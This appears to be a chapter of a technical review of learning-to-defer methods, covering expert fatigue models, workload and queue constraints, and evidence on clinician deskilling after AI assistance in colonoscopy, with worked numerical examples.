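Residents' reports show a steadier decline over the working week. Vosshenrich and others compared 117,402 reports drafted by radiology residents in Basel with the final versions that senior radiologists had reviewed. According to RSNA's *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting*, drafts from the end of a shift were 16% less similar to the final text than drafts from 8 a.m. Similarity rose for a while after lunch and was lowest on Fridays. The measure counts changed words, so it does not distinguish a missed tumour from a clumsy sentence. Similarity would also fall if harder scans arrived in the afternoon, or if senior radiologists edited more heavily then.

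A change in case mix can look like fatigue, and this may have happened in data from Norwegian breast screening. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by position in a batch, a run of readings without a 15-minute break. Radiologists caught 93.2% of the cancers in the first three positions and 83.7% of those after position 66. But true positives were almost twice as frequent in the first three positions, and Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiographers or the first reader had pointed out suspicious exams for early reading. If this put the more obvious cancers at the front of a batch, the detection rate would fall later even if nobody tired.

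After those positions were excluded and the results were adjusted for hour, weekday and radiologist, sensitivity fell only from 88.6% at position 10 to 86.9% at position 100, and specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.5%. Even this smaller fall in sensitivity is uncertain, because the study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had caught it.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had a better way to separate fatigue from case mix. They used data from an English trial with 360 readers and about 1.07 million women. In one arm, the two readers of each batch worked through it in opposite orders. If difficult cases had clustered at one end, the two readers would have shown opposite trends, but both recalled fewer women as they went on. Long sessions might have attracted a different kind of reader, so the researchers also compared only sessions above a given length, and the pattern remained.

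Between the start of a session and the 200th case, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55. The cancer detection rate did not change significantly. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that there was no vigilance decrement and that readers became more accurate because they raised fewer false alarms. They attribute this to a higher threshold for recalling a woman, with no loss in the ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue.

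The finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a decline. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 cases, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 4%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. The Norwegian rate of true positives fell by about 5% over a similar stretch, so the two studies agree better than their conclusions suggest.

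Whether such a shift helps or harms a deferral system depends on which cases the system defers. In the Norwegian data, accuracy in ordinary screening rises from 94.8% at position 10 to 95.5% at position 100, because nearly all the women are healthy. If half the images in a deferred set showed cancer, accuracy would fall from 91.7% to 91.2% with the same sensitivities and specificities.

Neither change is large. However, the English readers chose when to stop, so they could take a break when they felt tired. A deferral system that keeps sending cases removes that choice, and accuracy might then fall further. Results may also differ for other kinds of reading, though *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* reports no significant difference by day or hour.

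### FALCON: counting the cases an expert has read

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume a much larger decline. In their method, FALCON, the expert's accuracy depends on $n$, the number of cases the system has deferred so far in the session:

$$w(n)=\begin{cases}w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{n}{\hat n}\right)^2 & n\le\hat n\\[2mm] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(n-\bar n)}} & n>\hat n\end{cases}$$

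The upper line describes a warm-up, in which accuracy rises from $w_0$ to $w_{\text{peak}}$ over the first $\hat n$ cases. The lower line describes fatigue, in which accuracy falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor, $w_{\text{base}}$. Accuracy is halfway down at $\bar n$ cases, and $k$ sets how steep the fall is.

In the paper's first example curve, the expert's accuracy starts at 0.9, peaks at 1.0 and then falls towards 0.7, with a steepness of 0.1. For a session of 100 cases, the peak comes at the fifth deferred case and the midpoint of the decline at 37.5.

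| Deferred case | 1st | 5th | 20th | 30th | 40th | 44th | 45th | 60th | 100th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's accuracy | 90% | 100% | 96% | 90% | 83% | 80.3% | 79.6% | 73% | 70% |

Suppose the classifier is 80% accurate on every image. A rule that compares the classifier's accuracy with the radiologist's on each image defers the first 44 to the radiologist and leaves the rest to the classifier, because the radiologist's accuracy drops below 80% at the 45th. Together they get about 85 of the 100 right. A hospital that knew only the radiologist's average over a full session, 80.9%, would defer every image and get about 81 right.

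When all images are equally hard for the classifier, no rule can do better than this one. But if some are harder than others, the case-by-case rule makes a mistake. Suppose the classifier is 80% accurate on the first 50 images of the session and 60% accurate on the last 50.

| Who answers | Images deferred | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0 | 70.0 |
| Radiologist only | 100 | 80.9 |
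| Case-by-case rule | 94 | 81.5 |
| Classifier for the first 50, radiologist for the last 50 | 50 | 85.2 |

The case-by-case rule defers 44 of the first 50 images because the radiologist is still more accurate than the classifier. By the time the hard images arrive, the radiologist's accuracy has dropped to 80%, and it soon falls close to 70%. A planner would save the radiologist for the images on which the classifier is weak, and would get almost four more images right with little more than half as many deferrals.

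Because the model assumes that only the number of cases matters, deferring one extra image at any point pushes every later deferred image one step down the curve. The radiologist's expected number of correct answers therefore rises by the accuracy at the end of the sequence, even if the extra image came at the start, so this is the accuracy to compare with the classifier's. In the example, the radiologist's accuracy on the 50th deferred case is 76.7%, so the classifier should keep images on which it reaches 80%, even when the radiologist is fresh.

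How much planning helps depends on the order of the images. The case-by-case rule would get about 84 right if the two kinds were shuffled together, and it would match the planner if the hard half came first.

Zhang and colleagues model the problem as a Markov decision process, in which each choice brings a reward and changes the state in which the next one is made. The state is the current image together with $n$. The choice is whether the AI or the human handles the case, and the reward is 1 if the final answer is right. $n$ rises by one only when the case is deferred to the human. They train a neural network by trial and error on many simulated sessions, so that it learns to give up a small gain now for a larger one later.

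The process is "constrained" because the share of deferred cases must stay between a lower and an upper limit. For a coverage of about 40%, for example, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65% deferred. During training, a penalty on deferral grows whenever the share exceeds the upper limit, and a second penalty grows whenever it falls below the lower one. Both limits apply to the average over sessions, so a single session can still exceed the upper limit, which matters to a hospital whose radiologists can read only a limited number of cases a day.

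### How Zhang and colleagues tested it

Their benchmark, FA-L2D, consists of four image datasets and simulated experts with randomly drawn fatigue curves. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects, a session has 200 images and the experts' accuracy falls to between 40% and 50%. Sessions on the other datasets have 100 images. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage.

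| Dataset | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Chaoyang (colon tissue) | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Flickr10K (emotions in photographs) | 63.3 | 64.4 |
| MiceBone (microscope images of collagen fibres) | 84.6 | 86.1 |

FALCON's lead over the best rival grew with the expert's fatigue. When Zhang and colleagues trained each method for one particular fatigue pattern on CIFAR-100, the lead was 0.8 points with an expert whose accuracy stayed above 80%, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. With the steady expert, combining human and AI answers brought little or no benefit over using the human alone.

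None of the rival methods tracks how many cases the expert has handled, so these gains reflect both information about the expert's fatigue and planning for it. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by giving an ordinary deferral model a memory and an estimate of workload, but no training in planning. This model did better than the version without memory when few cases went to the human, but worse when many did. FALCON beat both throughout. Zhang and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, a case-by-case rule that uses the fatigue curve, so it is unclear how much of FALCON's advantage that rule would capture.

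In this benchmark, the simulated expert's accuracy depends only on how many cases it has already read, so at a given workload it is equally likely to err on every image. The main reason for learning to defer is that an expert does better on some cases than on others, but here a rejector cannot learn which images suit the human. In effect, FALCON learns when to move a confidence threshold.

In their section on "real-world human studies", Zhang and colleagues used a simulated expert on colon tissue and ran no new experiment with people. The expert's performance followed a curve from a 1997 study by Cowley and Gale, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. FALCON again did best. But a fall in correct recalls need not mean a fall in overall accuracy. The Norwegian radiologists also recalled fewer cancers as a batch went on, yet their accuracy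 in ordinary screening went up.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on simulated people and that the method treats every case as equally tiring. The method also allows no recovery within a session. Workload returns to zero only between sessions, as if after a night's sleep, so the model can't represent the improvement after lunch in the Basel data.

### EDA-L2D: following the expert over time

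Mou and colleagues replace the fixed curve with an expert term that can rise or fall in any pattern during the session. In the deferral rule of their method, EDA-L2D, this term is $P_t(m_t=y\mid x)$, where $t$ is the case's position in the sequence. The classifier's term does not depend on $t$, because the method assumes that the images and diseases do not change during the session.

Drift in the expert's accuracy matters only where it changes whether the expert or the classifier is more accurate. Suppose a radiologist is 85% accurate for half the day and 75% accurate for the other half. Images on which the classifier is 95% accurate should always stay with it, and images on which it is 60% accurate should always go to the radiologist. On images where the classifier is 80% accurate, the ideal rule defers in the radiologist's better half of the day and keeps the case in the worse half, which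 gives an average accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 80% under a fixed rule. If a tenth of all images were of this kind, the system's overall accuracy would rise by a quarter of a percentage point, or one extra correct answer in 400.

Mou and colleagues built two versions. The first has a shared classifier and a separate deferral output, or head, for each position in the sequence, so a 50-image session needs 50 heads. Each head learns how accurate the expert is at its position. The second uses a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one image to the next. Its inputs are the features of the current image and whether the expert's last observed answer was correct. The network receives this second input afresh at every step in training, but in use it gets a new value only after a deferral and keeps the last one until then. A system that seldom defers would therefore be slow to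 detect that the expert had recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest consulting the expert occasionally to check.

For their first test, Mou and colleagues looked for drift in CIFAR-10H, a set of image labels from 2,571 crowd workers who each answered 200 questions in a recorded order. Only 18 workers, or 0.7%, became more than 10 points less accurate between the first and second half of the session. The researchers chose three of these 18 as experts. Annotator 454 was almost perfect for 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004's accuracy fell to about 15% for some 20 images and then recovered, and annotator 54's changed more gently.

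The table gives the whole system's accuracy when simulated experts follow these workers' accuracy curves. The baseline is ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time.

| Method | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate heads | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent version | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent version without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

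The gains run from 0.9 to 3.5 points and are largest for the most erratic worker. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowers performance by at most 0.36 points, which is encouraging because a radiologist may not learn the true diagnosis for weeks. But feedback adds little here because the expert follows exactly the curve the system trained on, so the position in the sequence is already enough to predict the expert's accuracy.

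Mou and colleagues also replayed the three workers' 200 real answers, each at its original point in the session. Unlike the simulated answers, these depend on how difficult each image was. The recurrent version improved on ordinary learning to defer by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the first two gains were statistically significant. These results show that the method can handle errors that vary by image, but not that it can predict a lapse, because the accuracy curves used for training came from the same 200 answers. Those curves already included annotator 1004's drop in accuracy about halfway through the session.

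The tests in which the expert departs from the curve are more informative. When the expert's accuracy dropped by an extra 15 points for five images, the recurrent version's advantage for annotator 54 shrank from 0.9 points to 0.15. Feedback helped more in such dips, by up to 0.58 points for annotator 454. When the session ran ten images longer than in training and annotator 54 was 10 points less accurate than expected, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than ordinary learning to defer. The version with separate heads reused its last head for the extra images and stayed ahead in every such test.

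### The chest X-ray test and its amplified drift

Mou and colleagues then simulated a radiologist's working week on CheXpert, using the pattern in the Basel residents' reports. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that an image with a given finding receives a higher score than one without it. Averaged over 14 findings, AUROC was 0.792 with ordinary learning to defer, 0.837 with separate heads and 0.836 with the recurrent version. With a second pattern, based on the emergency department, it rose from 0.774 to about 0.807.

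Those gains depend on a drift that the researchers deliberately enlarged. They first stretched the weekly pattern so that accuracy ran from 69.5% to 88.5%. The low end is one radiologist's balanced accuracy on consolidation, and the high end is a balanced accuracy on fluid around the lungs. The range therefore reflects differences between radiologists and between diseases, and nobody had observed a single radiologist's accuracy vary that much within a week.

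Even so, Mou and colleagues found the drift "too small to change the deferral decision". They therefore doubled the differences between weekdays and multiplied those within a day by six for the general curve and by three for the emergency one. The resulting expert swings between about 50% and 100%. They call this a stress test, and it shows that the method can follow an expert who changes drastically. The result with the original, smaller drift is more useful to a hospital, because it suggests that a system would often make the same decisions whether or not it allowed for the time of day.

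### Whether accuracy falls with work or with time

The two methods make different assumptions about what makes an expert less accurate. In FALCON, only deferred cases tire the expert, so a radiologist who waits an hour while the classifier works is as fresh afterwards as before. In the EDA-L2D experiments, the expert's accuracy follows the same curve whether or not the system defers anything. Mou and colleagues borrow FALCON's warm-up and fatigue shape for a test on offensive tweets, but tie it to the position in the sequence instead of the number of deferrals. The recurrent version gained 1.3 points in that test, but they did not run FALCON for comparison.

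This choice matters in the earlier session, where the easier half comes first. The columns below apply the same fatigue curve once to the number of deferred cases and once to the position of the image.

| Rule | Correct if accuracy falls with cases read | Correct if accuracy falls with time |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case rule | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Hold the radiologist back for the last 50 | 85.2 | 75.7 |

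Saving the radiologist for the hard images gains almost four correct answers if the decline comes from work done, but loses five if it comes from time elapsed, because the policy then wastes the radiologist's best hour. Real fatigue probably depends on both, and on how demanding the cases are. The studies of radiologists do not separate the effects of time and workload, because the two rise together in ordinary reading.

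A deferral system could separate them, since it controls how many cases the radiologist gets each hour. The hospital would vary that number randomly between sessions, shuffle the deferred images within each session so that hard ones don't cluster at one end, and check the answers against independent reference labels. To reliably detect a fall from 80% to 75%, it would need about 1,100 labelled cases from the first halves of the sessions and the same number from the second halves. At 200 deferrals a day, collecting these would take about eleven days, or longer if the hospital wants a curve for each radiologist.

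No one has tried either method with working professionals. Nearly all the experts in both sets of experiments are simulations whose errors don't depend on how difficult the case is. The replayed crowd workers are the only exception. The largest clinical study found that readers became slightly more accurate during a session, so a hospital that used a standard fatigue curve could end up taking cases away from radiologists when they are most accurate.

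The two methods also differ in what a hospital must know about its staff. FALCON needs a count of deferred cases and a rough range of fatigue curves, which need not describe any particular person. EDA-L2D learns from answers marked right or wrong over a session, and the recurrent version can keep collecting them while in use. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use such records to monitor individual workers, and they want the records used only for deferral decisions. They add that a system takes over more cases when it estimates that its expert is tired, which reduces human oversight if the model is wrong, so experts should be able to override it.

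## What if there are more deferred cases than experts can handle?

The deferral rule compares the classifier's accuracy with the radiologist's on each image and does not account for how many images the radiologist already has to read. In the hospital example, it defers all 200 hard images. If the radiologist has time for only 100, the hospital has to choose which 100 the radiologist reads and either return the rest to the classifier or let them wait.

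### Which cases deserve the expert's time

If the hard images are all alike, it doesn't matter which ones the radiologist reads. The radiologist is right on 80% of them and the classifier on 60%, so each reading adds 0.2 correct diagnoses on average. Reading any 100 raises the total from 880 to 900, which is half the gain from reading all 200. This assumes the radiologist stays equally accurate through all 100 readings.

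The choice does matter if the same averages combine results from two kinds of image. Suppose that on 100 blurred images, the classifier is right on 50% and the radiologist on 65%, and that on 100 images with overlapping shadows, the classifier is right on 70% and the radiologist on 95%.

| Images the radiologist reads | Extra correct diagnoses | Total correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 200, with no limit on time | 40 | 920 |
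| The first 100 to arrive, half of each kind | 20 | 900 |
| The 100 blurred images | 15 | 895 |
| The 100 images with overlapping shadows | 25 | 905 |

The classifier does worst on the blurred images, but the radiologist struggles with them too. Sending those images to the radiologist therefore produces fewer correct diagnoses overall than sending images in order of arrival. The hospital should send the images where the radiologist's accuracy exceeds the classifier's by the most.

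Reading time can reverse this ranking. If a blurred image takes three minutes and one with overlapping shadows takes six, five hours are enough for all 100 blurred images, which adds 15 correct diagnoses, or for 50 of the others, which adds 12.5. The system should therefore defer when the gain per minute is high enough:

$$\frac{P(m=y\mid x)-\max_k P(y=k\mid x)}{\tau(x)}\;\geq\;\lambda$$

Here $\tau(x)$ is the reading time and $\lambda$ is the penalty per minute of reading, set just high enough that the deferred images fit into the time available.

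*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves a version of this for agents who may each take a fixed share of the cases. The best policy subtracts a constant, called a shadow price, from each agent's accuracy and gives the case to the agent with the highest result. With two agents, a scarce expert gets the cases where their accuracy most exceeds the other agent's, even if the expert is more accurate on every case. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) had already derived the best policy for a fixed model when the share of deferred cases is capped.

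A threshold on each case can therefore still be optimal, but the right threshold depends on which other cases could be sent to the expert. The consultation cost $c(x)$ in Mozannar and Sontag's loss could set this threshold only if demand and staffing never changed. If every image takes equally long to read, a fixed cost of 20 points would give the right threshold for the day in the table. The same cost would leave the radiologist idle on a day with only 80 blurred images, and on a day with 300 images of overlapping shadows, the system would defer all of them.

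Wu and colleagues adjust the penalty for using each agent as cases arrive. The system keeps a tally for each agent, which rises by 1 whenever that agent gets a case and falls by the agent's agreed share at every case, but never below zero. It then subtracts a multiple of the tally from the agent's estimated accuracy. A large multiple keeps all agents close to their shares, while a small one lets the system favour the most accurate agent for longer. The shares must be known and fixed, and the main version needs immediate feedback on whether each answer was right.

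### Holding coverage to a target during training

Developers can also build the limit into training, as Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do with a method called CL2DC in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*. According to their 2024 preprint, an ordinary deferral cost is a poor control because small changes to it often push coverage to 0% or 100%.

Researchers usually work around this by moving the threshold after training until the system defers the desired share. Zhang and colleagues object that this requires all the test cases in advance, though a hospital could avoid that problem by choosing the threshold on last month's images. Their other objection, which is harder to avoid, is that moving the threshold doesn't show what a model trained for that workload would achieve. On images of colon tissue, their model gave different accuracy curves when trained for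 60% coverage and for 20%.

CL2DC adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\beta_k\,\big[\max(0,\;\varepsilon-\bar g)\big]^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target coverage and $\bar g$ is the average probability that the system gives to letting the AI answer alone. With a target of 80% and an average of 70%, the penalty is 0.01 times $\beta_k$. The weight $\beta_k$ grows during training, so the model concentrates on accuracy early and on the target later.

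Even this controls actual coverage only approximately, because in use the system picks the option with the highest probability. If it gave the AI 45% and one expert 55% on every image, the AI's average probability would be 45%, but the AI would not handle any of the images.

CL2DC can also combine the AI's answer with that of a chosen expert. On chest X-rays with recorded labels from three experts, its accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage was 91.5%, compared with 90.1% for the best competing method. Zhang and colleagues applied the same coverage penalty to the competing methods, so this comparison does not measure how much the penalty helps.

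*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) controls workload without training a rejector. The classifier produces prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers. Lowering the allowed chance that a set omits the right answer makes the sets larger, so the system defers more cases. With one type of prediction set, raising that chance far enough makes the workload rise again, because some sets become empty and the system defers those cases too.

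Like FALCON's limits on deferral, CL2DC's target holds only on average. A radiologist with time for exactly the average number of deferred cases will get more than they can handle on about half of all days.

### DeCCaF: assigning a batch to a team

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) limits how many cases each expert can receive from each batch, such as a day's work. Its method, DeCCaF, begins with two separately trained models. One is an ordinary classifier that estimates the chance of fraud. The other takes a case and an analyst's identity and estimates the chance that the analyst would be right. Because this second model covers the whole team, it needs only one analyst's answer per training case and can use what analysts have in common.

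Next, DeCCaF weights the training cases for both models by the cost of getting each case wrong. If missing a fraud costs 1 and wrongly rejecting an honest customer costs 0.057, a fraudulent case counts about 18 times as much as an honest one.

For each new batch, DeCCaF then estimates how likely each analyst and the classifier are to decide each case correctly. A constraint-programming solver, which searches for the best combination that obeys fixed rules, assigns each case to one decision-maker and gives each analyst the number of cases they have time for. Managers set those numbers when the batch arrives, so a change in the rota does not require retraining. Alves and colleagues found no significant improvement from running the solver for more than 60 seconds.

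The cases have to be assigned together. Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, each have time for one case. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on the first case and a 90% chance on the second. Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. A system that assigns one case at a time gives the first to Ana and leaves Ben with the second, for an expected 1.55 correct answers. Swapping their cases raises the expected number to 1.80.

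The cost weighting appears to cause a problem in this last step. The weighted estimates rank the decision-makers correctly for a single case, but they measure the share of the possible cost that each would avoid, not the amount. The possible cost is about eight times as large for an application with a 50% chance of fraud as for one with a 1% chance (0.53 against 0.066). DeCCaF's published objective adds up the shares across a batch, so it could assign an analyst to avoid 20% of the small cost instead of 10% of the large one. Multiplying each estimate by the case's possible cost would correct this.

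Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications for bank accounts. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared the alerts. The main comparison method, adapted from work by Verma and others, trains a separate model for each analyst and sends each case to the best analyst who still has time. The table gives the average cost of errors per 100 alerts.

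| Alert model's false-alarm rate | Cost of wrongly rejecting a customer (missed fraud = 1) | Random assignment | Case-by-case rival | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. DeCCaF beat the rival method significantly in five of the six scenarios, each tested in 25 variations. In the top-row scenario, it won only 52% of the time. When the cost of a wrong rejection was lowest, neither method could reliably predict which answers the analysts would get right.

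DeCCaF differs from the rival method both in how it models the analysts and in how it assigns cases, so these results don't show how much the solver contributes. Alves and colleagues also limited the classifier to about a tenth of the alerts, although it could have handled them all, to test how well the system distributes work among analysts. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many cases should go to people.

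Formulas simulate the analysts by flipping the correct answer with a probability that depends on the application and the alert model's score. They don't account for analysts slowing down or getting careless when the queue is long. *FiFAR* (2023), a public fraud dataset for testing learning to defer, is larger, with 50 analysts and 300 test scenarios, but its analysts are synthetic too.

Alves and colleagues note that DeCCaF might give the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, whose measured accuracy would then fall. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that employers, who routinely evaluate analysts, can compare them fairly. These cases would also supply data for retraining.

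### When deferred cases wait in a queue

So far, each case has gone either to an expert with time to spare or back to the model. In practice, organisations often let cases wait. If the hospital defers 200 images a day and the radiologist reads 100, after ten days 1,000 images are waiting and a new one will wait another ten days. An immediate diagnosis from a 60% accurate classifier might be more useful than the radiologist's diagnosis ten days later.

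Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem on social media. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. In their model, the platform immediately keeps or removes each new post, decides whether to add it to the queue for human review, and chooses which waiting post a reviewer sees next. A reviewer can reverse the original decision, but until then a harmful post that was kept continues to do harm, and a wrongly removed one stays hidden.

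Reviewing nothing wastes the reviewers, while admitting everything makes the queue grow until posts lose their audience before anyone reads them. Lykouris and Weng show that any fixed threshold can do as badly as one of these extremes. Their algorithm, BACID, admits a post of type $k$ when

$$\beta\, r_k\,\ell_k \;\geq\; Q_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the expected loss per hour without review, $\ell_k$ is the number of hours people will view the post, and $Q_k$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The weight $\beta$ sets how long a queue the platform accepts. Suppose 30% of posts of one type are harmful and all errors are equally bad, so that $r_k$ is 0.3 if the platform keeps these posts up. With $\ell_k=400$ and $\beta=0.05$, BACID admits a new post only while six or fewer are waiting. If 5% are harmful instead, the limit is one. Reviewers then take a post from the type with the greatest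 queue length times review speed.

The platform also has to learn these losses from reviews. It gets labels only for the posts it admits, and only after they have waited. Lykouris and Weng describe a platform where half the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, and videos lose their audience much sooner. An algorithm that starts with optimistic estimates of what a review would gain still always puts the text posts first. It almost certainly never reviews a video, so it keeps nearly all the harmful ones up. The learning version of BACID adds a priority queue for types of post whose average harmfulness is still uncertain. The queue holds only one post at a time so that learning doesn't crowd out ordinary review.

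Lykouris and Weng compare BACID's average loss with that of an idealised plan that knows the arrival rates and reviewing capacity and never keeps an admitted post waiting. They prove that BACID's excess loss grows at most with the square root of the longest time a post stays in view. If posts stay in view four times as long, the upper bound on this excess roughly doubles, whereas under the two extreme policies the excess itself can quadruple. No fixed deterministic policy can improve on the square root in general. When the platform must also learn, the extra loss shrinks over time.

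The guarantee holds even when arrivals and staffing fluctuate without warning. But it assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, that the platform knows in advance how long each type of post stays in view and how fast people can review it, and that a post does the same harm every hour. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) drops the last assumption, because a post's views can rise and fall unpredictably, and proposes a near-optimal order of review for that case.

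*To Defer or Not to Defer?* applies a similar idea to language models. The system defers a question when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the penalty for adding one more case to the current queue. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, each waiting case adds 0.01 per round, and the experts finish one case per round with probability one half. The fifth case in the queue then adds about 0.1 to the total waiting penalty and the twentieth adds 0.4, even if no more cases arrive. The system might therefore defer a question with a 15% risk of error when the queue is short, but answer it itself when the queue is long.

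The system learns from completed reviews how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. It starts with pessimistic estimates because an optimistic system might accept the model's answers too early and never get the labels that would correct its estimates. In tests with Qwen language models, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts cleared each question before the next round, but mattered a great deal when they were slower. This work, too, assumes that the experts are always right.

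### Cases that arrive singly and experts who are absent

DeCCaF needs a whole batch before it can assign any case in it. If X-rays arrive evenly over an eight-hour day and the hospital assigns them at the end, the average image waits four hours before a radiologist can start on it. Hourly batches cut this to half an hour, but the solver then cannot save a radiologist's time for a more valuable image that might arrive later without a forecast of arrivals.

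The solver also takes each expert's capacity as given. Suppose the hospital assigns its radiologist 150 images that take equally long to read. They include all 100 with overlapping shadows, on which the radiologist is 25 percentage points more accurate than the classifier, and 50 blurred ones, on which the advantage is 15 points. The radiologist falls ill after reading 100, and the other 50 go back to the classifier. The hospital loses 7.5 expected correct diagnoses if the radiologist started with the overlapping shadows, but 12.5 if the blurred images came first. The order of reading therefore matters even after the images are assigned. The classifier must also be able to take over, which is why Alves and colleagues advise against joint training.

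BACID copes better with absences because it needs no staffing plan. When reviewers are absent, the queue grows and the system admits fewer posts to it. But it reacts only once a backlog has formed, and it treats all reviewers as interchangeable, so it cannot send a case to the person most likely to get it right.

The method by Wu and colleagues does distinguish between experts and takes cases one at a time, but its fixed shares cause trouble when a radiologist is away. If the hospital doesn't report the absence, the system keeps sending that radiologist cases. If it does, the colleagues who fill in build up high tallies, so the radiologist gets unusually many cases after returning, until the shares even out.

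## What if the expert's skill changes over months, or the expert is replaced?

A radiologist who returns after months away may read scans less accurately than before, or the hospital may have hired a replacement. Fatigue follows a similar pattern every day, so a method such as EDA-L2D can learn that pattern from many sessions. Slower changes may happen only once, in which case the method has no repeated examples to learn from.

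Experts can gain skill through practice and feedback, and can lose it when a machine takes over cases they used to practise on. When an expert is replaced, the accuracy on record is the previous expert's.

### Skill loss in colonoscopy

The best-known clinical evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor works. After its introduction, the examination date determined whether the system was on.

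The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI system was introduced with those done in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. The same 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, worked in both periods.

| Period | Examinations | Share that found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
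| Before the introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and adjusting for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms made little difference.

The patients may still have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the extra patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen without any loss of skill. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had initially been highest,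 which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The examinations with AI add to this doubt. Randomised trials of such systems found an average gain of 8 percentage points in detection, but the Polish centres' detection rate with AI was 3 points below their original rate without it. A change in patients would lower detection both with and without AI, and so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The 3-point difference could also be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues favour skill loss, and suggest that it may have inflated the gains reported in the trials by weakening the doctors in the comparison groups.

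To rule out an unrelated trend over time, the researchers say that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. But that also makes it less likely that the doctors really lost skill in three months. A lapse in attention fits the timing better, and the researchers suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it. The difference matters to a hospital because attention might recover soon after the AI is gone, while lost skill would need retraining.

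In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and focus on other parts of the task. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails or misleads. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

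The literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors for three years at a single centre where half of the endoscopy units had detection software, and commentators have found its results reassuring. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tests for both gains and losses in skill, measured by the share of examinations that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

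### Assistance and deferral are different exposures

In all three colonoscopy studies, the doctors kept examining patients themselves, with a machine pointing things out some of the time. A deferral system instead takes cases away from the expert. In the hospital example, the radiologist goes from reading 1,000 images to reading 200, all of them hard, and may get no help with those.

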